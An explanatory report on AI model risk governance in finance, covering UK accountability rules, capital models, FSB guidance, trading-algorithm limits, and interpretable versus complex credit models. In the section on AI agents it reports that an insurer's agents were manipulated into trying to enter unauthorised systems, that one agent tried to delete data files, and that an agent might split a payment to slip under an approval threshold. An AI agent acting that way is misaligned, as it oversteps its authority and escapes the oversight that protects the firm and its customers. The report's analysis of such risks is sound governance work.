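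Firms seem comfortable with SS1/23. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants described it as pragmatic and said that principles left them room to innovate. They were speaking to their own supervisor, though under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous to outsiders. After the meetings, two of the Bank's deputy governors, Breeden and Woods, told the Chancellor that firms' risk management would need to evolve as they deployed more complex AI. Crowdfund Insider reports that the PRA planned to refine its approach further during 2026.

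Under the Senior Managers Regime, British regulators can also take action against a named executive if the firm breaks a rule in that executive's area and the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to make one senior manager accountable for its whole framework for managing model risk.

This could make an executive more cautious than the bank's shareholders would like. Suppose a complex model would add £5 million a year to profits but has a 1% annual chance of a failure that costs the bank £50 million. The expected loss is only £500,000 a year, so the bank gains on average. But the responsible manager might get only a slightly larger bonus if the model works and lose their career if it fails, so keeping the scorecard is a sensible choice for that manager.

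However, a manager cannot rely on a scorecard alone as a defence. A manager with a complex model, a critical validation report and minutes of the meetings that acted on it would have better evidence of having taken reasonable steps than one with a simple model that nobody had checked for five years. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the FCA does not intend to write AI-specific rules but wants firms to be able to show how their governance works in practice. Personal accountability therefore encourages firms to keep records at least as much as to choose readable models.

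The manager's task also changes with the system's autonomy. At level 3 of the scale in the Mills Review, where AI recommends and a person decides, the manager must make sure the people deciding have the time and training to do so. At level 5, where AI acts within set boundaries, the manager is accountable for those boundaries. Nearly half of the UK firms using or planning to use AI in 2024 said they only partly understood their technology, which would make the boundaries difficult to set and defend.

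### Models that determine a bank's capital

Supervisors are strictest about models that calculate how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and large banks may estimate the required amount from their own predictions of default. Under the international Basel rules, the requirement for each pound of home loans is:

*K* = *LGD* × { *N*[ (*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*) ] − *PD* }

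Here *PD* is the predicted chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and *LGD* is the share of the loan the bank would lose if that happened. *R*, which the rules set at 0.15 for home loans, reflects how much borrowers tend to default together. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is its inverse. The formula estimates the losses in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, and subtracts the losses the bank expects in an average year.

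If the probability of default (*PD*) is 1% and the loss given default (*LGD*) is 20%, the bank needs about £2 million of capital for £100 million of loans. If its model predicts a *PD* of 0.5% for the same borrowers, it needs only about £1.25 million. The bank profits from a lower prediction even if it is wrong, and a recession may not expose the error for several years. The lender and the regulator therefore have different interests in the same prediction, as in the theory of Blattner and colleagues.

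EU law therefore requires these estimates to be plausible and intuitive, and human judgement to complement the statistical model. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. Banks may use machine learning, but the ECB expects them to show that their models are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity.

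Two other features of the rules favour simple models. A bank needs permission before it makes a material change to an approved capital model, so it cannot freely retrain one every month. It must also use the same ratings in its everyday lending and risk management, which is meant to stop it from showing the supervisor a flattering model while using a better one internally. A bank that chooses a readable model for its capital calculation therefore has a reason to use that model, or a similar one, to approve loans. This may explain some of the caution about credit models at large European banks, but it cannot explain caution at fintech lenders that do not use their own models for capital.

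### Choosing a simpler model or adding controls

The FSB's June draft addresses the choice more directly. It suggests choosing a more explainable model at the design stage if a complex one would not perform significantly differently. If the complex model is better, the firm can use it with compensating controls. If these controls cannot bring the risk within the firm's own limits, the firm should consider a more explainable model, or one without AI, even if it performs worse.

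A lender might have a black-box model that would prevent £1 million more in losses each year than its scorecard. The FSB's controls include narrowing the model's permitted uses, stress testing it, validating it more extensively, comparing it with another model and having people check its outputs more closely. The lender might exclude applicants whose circumstances are rare in its data, compare every decision with the scorecard's and send the largest disagreements to an underwriter. If these controls cost £400,000 a year, the black box is still worth using. But if the lender still cannot tell whether the model would fail in a recession, under the FSB's approach it would return to the scorecard despite the £1 million benefit.

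The FSB sees explainability as a way to hold people accountable, judge whether a model is sound and comply with the law. A firm can sometimes achieve the same things in other ways. The FSB recommends using two or more explanation methods together because any one of them can mislead. Supervisors also need explanation methods. In Project Noor, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities from Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia on a prototype that would let supervisors examine banks' models independently.

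The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Reliance depends partly on how much autonomy the system has, so a bank that involves a person in the decisions could lower its rating, and with it the amount of testing and paperwork. That gives the bank an incentive to involve people, at least nominally.

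These texts are more advisory than binding. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), which covers the final version that the FSB published on 15 October 2026, describes the 12 practices as voluntary and says smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need less. The final version still favours explainable models where appropriate and additional controls where transparency is limited. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it was "strongly aligned" with an approach that focuses on outcomes and risk. A bank with the staff to validate hundreds of complex models would naturally prefer such an approach to a rule that banned some of them.

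### Limits on trading algorithms

Nobody can approve each order in fast trading, so market supervisors require software that checks each order against limits before it reaches the exchange, and a way to shut the algorithm down. In the EU, these duties come from MiFID II, the main law on investment markets, and its detailed rules on algorithmic trading. Britain kept similar rules when it left the EU. In the United States, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one.

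The table covers common controls under the two regimes. Each leaves a gap that another has to close.

| Control | What it does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Rejects an order priced too far from the market | A huge order at a normal price |
| Maximum order size | Rejects any single order above a set value or volume | Thousands of small orders |
| Message limit | Caps how many orders and changes the firm can send | A few large mistaken orders |
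| Repeated-execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of trades until a member of staff restarts it | Damage done before the count is reached |
| Credit or capital threshold | Rejects orders that would take total exposure above a set amount | Losses on positions below that amount |

Suppose a faulty algorithm buys £10,000 of shares 1,000 times a second. Each order is small and sensibly priced, but the firm is spending £10 million a second. EU rules require monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds. If the alert takes the full five seconds and a trader needs another 30 to understand it and press the kill switch, the firm will have bought £350 million of shares. An automatic £50 million exposure limit would have stopped the algorithm after five seconds.

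MiFID II requires firms to have a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, but it cannot undo completed trades. An algorithm might buy £20 million of shares and be about to sell futures to offset the risk when somebody shuts it down. The firm then owns the shares without the offsetting futures, and a person has to decide quickly whether to sell. Shutting down an out-of-control algorithm is usually right, but the firm needs to plan how it will handle any positions left open.

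The limits also need to be binding. Some systems only show a warning that the trader can dismiss, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022. The American rule places the controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, so that customers cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, whose software ran out of control in 2012, when the rule was already in force.

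Neither regime requires the trading model to be interpretable. The EU rules require firms to test algorithms before using them and to review them every year, but compliance staff need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work. A trading firm can measure its results within seconds and cap its own losses, so it has less need to understand why a model buys. A lender would have more trouble copying this approach, because capping the total amount it lends would not reveal that its model is refusing good applicants.

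### Approval triggers for AI agents

An AI agent can act as quickly as a trading algorithm and do many more kinds of things. The FSB points out that an agent can be dangerous even when its task is minor. An agent that sorts documents matters little to a bank's survival, but it might have access to sensitive customer data or important computer systems. So although firms in the surveys rated most of their AI as low in materiality, this does not show that most of it was low in risk.

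In the June draft, the FSB suggested prohibiting some actions and requiring approval for others, such as payments above a certain value. It also suggested giving each agent only the access its task requires, recording its intermediate steps, and in some cases having a person make the payment. Some banks already certify an agent for use within defined limits, and can then reuse it elsewhere without examining it from scratch.

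The final text goes further on human approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. It also wants more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. The FSB cited responses to its draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the technology's distinct risks. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

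A trigger for human approval can fail if it is poorly defined. Suppose a company's bank lets an agent pay invoices of up to £5,000 without approval. A fraudster who learns this can send four invoices for £4,900 instead of one for £19,600. The agent might also split a large payment itself if it has instructions to pay promptly and the approver is slow. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the total paid to each supplier, much as a trading firm limits total exposure as well as the size of each order.

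The FSB also dropped the June draft's advice that firms using many agents should adapt their personnel procedures and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune reports that the FSB instead tells firms in the final text to recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible, because an employee told to clear the backlog of suspicious payments by Friday would know not to release them all, while an agent might need to be told. A penalty clause in a contract would also not make an agent more careful.

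### Accountability or approval

Some officials doubt that human approval can remain the main safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in Portugal that having a person in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported that she also said existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and called for more sophisticated governance and accountability.

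The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. If it takes 200 steps and has an independent 0.1% chance of error at each, about 18% of its tasks will contain at least one error. A person who spends one minute checking each step needs more than three hours per task, which could be longer than doing the work by hand. Checking only the final result is faster but can miss a harmful step, such as copying customer data to the wrong place. This is why the FSB, in its draft, prefers a human in command for agents.

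Accountability also gives firms a reason to fix the causes of errors. An executive who must answer for an agent's results can pay for better tests, restrict the agent's access or withdraw it, while an employee who approves individual cases usually cannot.

The argument for the opposite view is that accountability mostly takes effect after the harm. If an agent sends £3 million to a fraudster, fining an executive two years later does not recover the money, but requiring a second signature might have prevented the payment. Accountability is even weaker when nobody notices the mistake, such as when a model wrongly refuses a loan.

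Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI. The authority's concern extends to repetitive back-office tasks, which bank executives often present as the safest to automate.

The officials who stress accountability have the better case for high-volume work where a firm can detect and reverse mistakes. A bank that mislabels 50 customer emails can correct them the next day, and paying someone to approve every label would be a waste. Their case is much weaker for large payments, deleted records and other rare actions that are hard to undo, because approving a few of these each day takes little time. The FSB's final guidance, with its approval triggers, is closer to this division than to either view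 alone.

Both approaches rely on people who still know how to do the work. DIGIT lists the loss of staff skills among the risks in the FSB's final report. An executive who replaces a payments team with an agent remains accountable for the payments, but when a trigger sends an unusual payment for approval, the bank may have nobody left who can recognise what is wrong with it.

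## Accuracy tests of interpretable and complex models

A lender that chooses an interpretable model spends less on validating it and explaining its results, but may predict defaults less accurately. On ordinary credit records, the difference in accuracy is often small if the lender uses a modern interpretable model. Complex models probably have a larger advantage on raw data such as bank transactions, but their post-hoc explanations can depend on technical choices that applicants never hear about.

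### How a scorecard produces reasons

An example scorecard has three characteristics and a cut-off of 100 points. One applicant uses most of their available credit, has a fairly short credit history and has not applied for other credit recently.

| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation (share of credit limits in use) | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 50 | 25 |
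| Recent credit applications | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Total** | **75** | **150** | **75** |

The total of 75 is below the cut-off, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender uses the shortfalls to choose the reason codes, the main reasons it gives the applicant. The applicant lost 50 points for utilisation and 25 for length of history, so the lender gives those reasons in that order.

The order of the reasons depends on the comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that American rules also accept a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. If those applicants average 25 points for utilisation, 45 for length of history and 30 for recent applications, this applicant is 15 points behind on utilisation, 20 behind on length of history and 10 ahead on recent applications. Length of history is now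 the main reason, although the applicant and the scorecard have not changed.

Lenders usually derive the points from logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + β*ₙxₙ*

Here *p* is the chance of default, each *x* is a characteristic and each β is its weight. The left-hand side is the log odds of default. Before fitting the weights, the lender typically divides each characteristic into bands and replaces each band with its "weight of evidence". This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of defaulters who fall in the band to the share of non-defaulters who do. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of non-defaulters have utilisation above 80%, that band's value is ln 3, or about 1.1.

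This makes the calculation easy to follow but ignores context. Utilisation of 85% counts the same for someone with fifteen clean years of credit as for someone with a two-year history and recent missed payments. Bands also create jumps, so someone with 23 months of history might fail where someone with 24 months would pass. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo object that a lender cannot sensibly explain a refusal that depends on which side of such a boundary an applicant falls.

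### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

More complex models can take context into account because their inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. That makes it harder to say how much each input contributed. A small example has only two inputs, the number of missed payments (*M*) and the number of credit cards at their limit (*C*):

*risk* = 10*M* + 5*C* + 5*MC*

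The lender refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 20. An applicant with two missed payments and four full cards has a risk of 20 + 20 + 40 = 80. The last 40 points come from the combination of missed payments and full cards.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide these points by comparing the applicant with a baseline borrower. The method replaces the baseline's characteristics with the applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages each characteristic's effect across the orders. Suppose the baseline borrower has no missed payments and one full card, for a risk of 5. Changing the missed payments first adds 30 points, and changing the cards then adds 45. In the other order, the cards add 15 and the missed payments add 60. The averages are 45 points for missed payments and 30 for cards, which add up to the whole difference of 75.

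For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *j* is:

φ*ⱼ* = Σ*ₛ* [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *j*) − *f*(*S*) ]

*S* is a set of inputs already changed to the applicant's values, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output after those changes. The sum covers every set that leaves out *j*, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. An exact calculation needs 2*ⁿ* outputs, or about a million for 20 inputs.

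With a different baseline, the same applicant gets a different main reason:

| Baseline borrower | Difference in risk | Due to missed payments | Due to full cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, one full card | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| One missed payment, no full cards | 70 | 20 | 50 |

The lender would approve both baseline borrowers, and the arithmetic is correct in both rows. Nair and colleagues suggest several baselines, including a typical borrower and the approved borrower closest to the applicant. Comparing the applicant with the closest approved borrower shows the smallest change that would have secured the loan, but this baseline varies between applicants, which makes the lender's method harder to explain.

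Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit records to test how much the explanation for a refusal depends on the baseline, meaning the borrowers an applicant is compared with. They trained a gradient-boosting model and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. One baseline was a random group of borrowers who had narrowly passed, and the other was the narrowly passing borrowers most similar to the applicant. Switching between them changed the main reason given in 32% of refusals. The model's errors had a smaller effect. Replacing the trained model with the true formula for default, which the researchers knew because they had written it, changed the main reason in only about 7% of refusals.

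In an extreme case from the same simulation, the applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of their credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, missed payments were the main reason and card use slightly favoured the applicant, but card use became the main reason when the comparison was with similar borrowers, who had all missed payments too. Both explanations describe the model correctly, so a lender should fix its baseline in advance. Otherwise, staff could choose whichever baseline gives the more convenient reasons.

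### Additive models and other compromises

Additive models are more flexible than scorecards but still readable. They give each characteristic its own curve instead of a single weight or a few bands, and add up the results. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular version that can also include selected pairs of characteristics:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fⱼₖ*(*xⱼ*, *xₖ*)

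The software builds each curve *fⱼ* from many small decision trees that use only that curve's characteristic. It takes the characteristics in turn, each time correcting a little of the remaining error, and may repeat the cycle thousands of times. Each finished curve has its own graph, so a loan officer can find the applicant's income on one graph and utilisation on another, read off the curves' values at those points and add them up. An ordinary gradient-boosting model can't be graphed this way because each of its trees can combine several characteristics.

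Another compromise, penalised logistic tree regression, keeps logistic regression and adds yes-or-no rules taken from very small decision trees. One rule might be "utilisation above 70%" and another "utilisation below 70% and more than three recent applications". A penalty on the weights removes rules that add little.

Lenders can also constrain a black-box model without making it interpretable. A monotonicity constraint can ensure that an extra missed payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk if everything else stays the same. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared gradient-boosting models with and without such constraints on five public datasets. The constraints reduced accuracy by about 0.1% on 225,277 peer-to-peer loans. The largest reduction, about 2.4%, was on a much smaller set of Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 characteristics.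 The average squared error of the predicted probabilities for those companies also rose by about 13%.

A constraint can improve a model's predictions on new data by stopping it from learning accidental patterns. Nair and colleagues trained two neural networks, one with constraints and one without, on 50,000 simulated card customers. The constrained network did slightly worse on its training data but slightly better on new customers.

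### From early benchmarks to 2026

Most of these comparisons use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In the best-known older benchmark, Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight retail credit datasets in 2015. Methods that combined many models did best, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) puts their advantage at 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. Gunnarsson and colleagues found in 2021 that deep neural networks, despite their complexity, did not beat tree-based methods on ordinary credit tables. They thought the networks had more potential with unusual data such as text.

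In 2018 FICO (formerly Fair Isaac) organised a public contest to build and explain a model of home-equity credit lines, which let owners borrow against their houses. The data covered about 10,000 applicants, half of whom had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments. One winning entry, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), had two rules with three conditions each. It classified 72% of applicants correctly, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. A lender using the two rules would therefore misclassify about 20 more applicants in every 1,000 than one using the best model. That difference is modest given how simple the rules are, but it could still be expensive for a large bank.

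A team at Duke University entered a competition with an additive model that scores each group of related characteristics separately, then combines the scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues argue in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) that such models may be as accurate as black boxes if carefully designed.

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested another way to build an interpretable model. They trained XGBoost, a black-box gradient-boosting program, on all 87 characteristics of loans from the peer-to-peer platform Lending Club, and used Shapley values to rank the characteristics. They then trained an EBM on the top few, and it made its predictions without XGBoost. Its accuracy barely improved when they used more than ten characteristics.

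*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, performed best, with an average AUC of 0.764 against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best gradient-boosting program. A tabular foundation model learns from huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, then takes in a lender's past loans and new applicants together and predicts without further training. It is even harder to interpret than gradient boosting because each prediction depends on the past loans supplied with it as well as on its original training.

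The table compares AUCs from the two studies. The Baesens rows come from side experiments in which the researchers removed loans to make defaults rarer or the sample smaller.

| Test | Interpretable model | Gradient boosting | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues, 87 characteristics | Logistic regression 0.665; EBM 0.674 | 0.669 | not tested |
| Schwartz and colleagues, top 20 characteristics | EBM 0.672 | 0.664 | not tested |
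| Baesens and colleagues, 15% of loans default | Logistic regression 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| Baesens and colleagues, 0.25% of loans default | Logistic regression 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |
| Baesens and colleagues, only 750 loans | Logistic regression 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |

Gradient boosting was clearly more accurate than logistic regression only in the third row, where the data included many defaults. When defaults were very rare, gradient boosting had too few examples to learn from and was slightly less accurate. A small lender, or one whose customers rarely default, may therefore gain little by replacing a simple model with gradient boosting.

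The gap of 0.054 in the third row also probably overstates how much accuracy a lender would lose by keeping a good scorecard. Baesens and colleagues gave logistic regression most characteristics as plain numbers, without the bands that let a scorecard follow curved relationships. None of their 33 methods was an EBM, so their benchmark does not show how much accuracy the best interpretable models would have lost. Schwartz and colleagues tested an EBM, but on only one dataset, and they did not tune XGBoost extensively.

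A model can rank applicants well and still give wrong default probabilities. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. CatBoost overestimated it by 1.3 points, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1. A lender that only needs to pick the safest 80% of applicants can ignore such errors, but a bank has to correct the probabilities before using them to set interest rates or calculate its capital.

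### What a small gap is worth

A gap of 0.01 in AUC sounds trivial, so it helps to convert it into loans. Suppose 100,000 people apply to a lender that approves the safest 80%, and 5% of all applicants would default. If the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow two bell curves of equal width, then:

*AUC* = Φ(*d* / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. One can use *d* to calculate how many of the 5,000 future defaulters are among the 80,000 approved borrowers.

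| AUC | Future defaulters approved |
|---|---|
| 0.716 | 2,670 |
| 0.750 | 2,400 |
| 0.760 | 2,320 |
| 0.770 | 2,230 |

With 100,000 applicants, raising AUC from 0.75 to 0.76 avoids about 80 defaults. If a default costs $5,000 and a good loan earns $500, replacing 80 defaulters with 80 good borrowers is worth about $440,000. The gap between logistic regression (0.716) and gradient boosting (0.770) in the third row of the previous table would be worth about $2.4 million. With 5,000 applicants, an extra 0.01 is worth about $22,000, much less than a specialist's salary.

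The lender approves the same number of people with either model, so each extra defaulter it approves under the weaker model takes the place of someone who would have repaid. With an AUC of 0.716, the lender rejects about 440 more applicants who would have repaid than with an AUC of 0.770. A less accurate model therefore also harms applicants, even if the lender explains its refusals clearly.

Banks that calculate their capital requirements from their own models may gain more from machine learning. Schwartz and colleagues cite research by Alonso and Carbo showing that it could reduce required capital by 12.4% to 17%. Lower capital benefits the public only if the new predictions are accurate.

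### Transactions, text, fraud and markets

Scorecards and additive models need inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as income or the number of missed payments. A bank's raw records are long lists of dates, amounts and shop names. To use them in an interpretable model, someone must first summarise them, for instance as "months since the last salary payment". The model cannot use any pattern the summary omits.

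Large companies now train models directly on such records. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes models built by the financial app company Revolut. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Revolut trained them on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users, and Visa trained a similar model on six billion card transactions. Revolut's largest model, with a billion adjustable values, did much better at credit scoring than one with ten million. No scorecard could reproduce a calculation of that size, so complex models probably have their largest advantage over interpretable ones on this kind of data. However, both models in the comparison are black boxes, so it does not show how far a scorecard using carefully made summaries of the records would fall behind.

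The same models did poorly at detecting money laundering. They process each customer's history separately, while launderers often move money through several accounts. The lack of information about links between customers mattered more than the size of the model.

Text and images raise a similar problem, because a single word or pixel means little on its own. A lender can sometimes combine the two kinds of model. For example, a language model could extract the rent from a scanned lease for a scorecard to use, and staff could check that figure against the document. If the language model instead gave the lease a "risk score" of 63, staff could not check the score in this way, and the scorecard would contain a black box.

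Fraud is rare, so a high AUC makes a fraud model look better than it is. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.983 for an EBM on a public set of card payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments produces about eleven false alarms for each fraud it catches. Small improvements can therefore save much staff time, which gives banks a stronger reason to accept a black box.

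Market data are plentiful, but patterns in prices can disappear once traders exploit them, so the extra patterns a complex model learns may not last. The bank in the FSB's case study that dropped its machine-learning trading model found that the model did not consistently beat the older one.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke and a member of its FICO team, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should build interpretable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations encourage bad practice and could cause great harm.

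If a simple explanation matched a black box in every case, the lender could use the explanation as its model instead. If it does not always match, it is wrong for some applicants, and the lender may not know which ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and that most people never try to build an interpretable alternative.

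Chen and colleagues use two possible messages about one credit score to show how explanations can confuse consumers. The first says that low use of credit is good, and the second says that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. The messages are compatible, since someone can have many accounts and use little of the credit on each, but the consumer cannot tell from them whether to borrow more or less. A scorecard with the same two characteristics could produce the same messages, so the example shows a need for clearer advice more than a fault peculiar to black boxes.

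Defenders of black boxes have a good answer to the logical argument. An exact Shapley calculation runs the model itself, not a simpler substitute, and divides the difference between two of its outputs among the inputs, as in the example of missed payments and full cards. Such an explanation can be perfectly accurate, though only for the chosen baseline. Zest AI (2025) similarly distinguishes its own methods from post-hoc methods it considers problematic, and says an experiment confirmed that its own are accurate, but the company sells lending models and so has an interest in the result.

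Another reply is that readability is a matter of degree, and even an EBM can be baffling once it includes pairs of characteristics. In one pair, Schwartz and colleagues found that high earners with small loans looked riskier than low earners with large ones. But they could see the odd pattern and leave it out with little effect on their results, because adding up to nine pairs improved performance by at most 0.4%.

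Rudin's argument is the more convincing one for ordinary credit records, because a lender can easily try an EBM and will often lose little or no accuracy. It is weaker for raw transactions, where an interpretable model could mean refusing many more people who would have repaid. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an early account of the Duke entry, reported that the FICO data did not seem to need a black box, but that it was unclear whether the same was true elsewhere in finance.

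Gradient boosting was nevertheless the most common type of model in the 2024 UK survey. Some firms may have found larger differences in accuracy on their own data than researchers find on public data. Others may never have tested an additive model, particularly if they already had staff and software for gradient boosting.

### Can firms trust post-hoc explanations?

A post-hoc explanation should be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model did. It should also be stable, so that irrelevant changes do not alter it. One way to test faithfulness is to change the characteristics that an explanation names and see whether this improves the prediction more than changing others does.

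The American non-profit FinRegLab worked with Blattner and Spiess of Stanford on one of the main tests of explainability tools for lenders. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* covers tools from seven technology companies and free software, including SHAP, the most widely used program for Shapley values. It assesses their fidelity, consistency and usefulness for meeting legal duties. FinRegLab concluded that such tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent use. Because these findings are general, a lender still has to test its chosen tool on its own model.

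Later studies suggest that the stability of importance rankings depends heavily on the model. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) ranked the inputs of several fraud models by importance on 30 different samples of payments. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking every time, XGBoost scored 0.99 and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, scored 0.50. A bank could reasonably put the XGBoost ranking in its model documentation, but the LSTM's ranking might be quite different on another sample.

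That test concerned overall rankings, and explanations for individuals can be less stable. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), age counted in favour of some people and against others of almost the same age. This instability may have come from the model rather than the explanation method, because Shapley values can be stable only if the model is. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that, in a model of card defaults, the consistency of explanations varied with the importance of each characteristic. Lenders should therefore test the stability of each reason they intend to give, not just of the explanation as a whole.

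Explanation methods can also give different results for the same model. On a well-known set of German loans, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared SHAP with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. The two methods' lists of the ten most important characteristics had only six in common.

The scale used for averaging also affects the result. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which an applicant's missing information is equally likely to imply a 50% or a 98% chance of default. Averaging the probabilities gives 74%, but averaging the log odds and converting back gives 88%. Two programs could therefore assign different importance to the missing information even if neither has a bug.

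Scorecards avoid most of these problems, but an explanation that describes a scorecard exactly can still be misleading about the borrower. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated applicants for whom a short credit history was a bad sign if their utilisation was low and a good sign if it was high. Standard weight of evidence got the direction of the effect right for only 28% of the applicants for whom length of history mattered, compared with 99% for an estimate based on gradient boosting. Because the researchers built this reversal into the simulation, the result does not show how often this error occurs in real scorecards.

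### Borrowers missing from the tests

Researchers mostly use public data, which can differ greatly from a bank's own. Only two of the 14 default datasets that Baesens and colleagues used were proprietary. The German dataset has only 1,000 loans, and Koklev tested on 300 of them, too few to tell whether the constraints helped or hurt. Some foundation models are trained on real tables, which may include public datasets later used to test them, so the researchers checked the documented training data for overlap.

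Random test samples can also overstate a model's accuracy. If a lender trains and tests on loans from the same years, the test borrowers faced the same economy as the training borrowers. Schwartz and colleagues used a more realistic test, training on loans made up to July 2015 and testing on later ones. Koklev did something similar for Lending Club but split the other four datasets at random.

The most serious gap is that lenders have no repayment records for applicants they refused. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, 8.7% of all applicants would default. An earlier lending policy accepted 69% of applicants, and only 3.3% of those defaulted, so about 21% of the people it refused would have defaulted. Training models on accepted borrowers alone doubled the typical error in estimating how an applicant's card use related to default. Part of the increase arose because the models had fewer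 loans to learn from and defaults were rarer among them.

The limits of accuracy tests matter most when a lender adopts a new model to approve people its old one refused. A test on past borrowers may show that the black box has an AUC 0.02 higher than the scorecard, but the test includes nobody the old model refused. A flexible model can give erratic predictions for these people because it has no similar cases to learn from. An additive model can be wrong about them too, but staff can inspect its curves to see where they extend beyond the data.

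## Laboratory and online experiments on human review

A lender may keep a person in charge, whichever kind of model it uses, because it assumes that the person improves the decisions. Banks find this hard to check on real loans. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a reviewer relied too heavily on a system without knowing the right output. In an experiment, researchers know or define the right answer, so they can count how often reviewers correct errors and how often they spoil good decisions. On average, people in these experiments decided better with AI than without it, but the AI alone often did better still.

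### The average effect of adding a person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

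The experiments used different units, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *SD*

*M*₁ is the average score of people working with the AI, *M*₀ is the average score of the comparison group, and *SD* is the typical spread of scores. *J*, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate differences.

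For example, people might judge 62 of 100 loans correctly alone and 70 with the AI, while the AI alone gets 73 right. If the standard deviation is 12 and each group has 50 people, *g* is about 0.66 compared with people alone and −0.25 compared with the AI alone. The first comparison is relevant to a bank that must keep a person in the loop for legal reasons, and the second to a bank that is free to automate.

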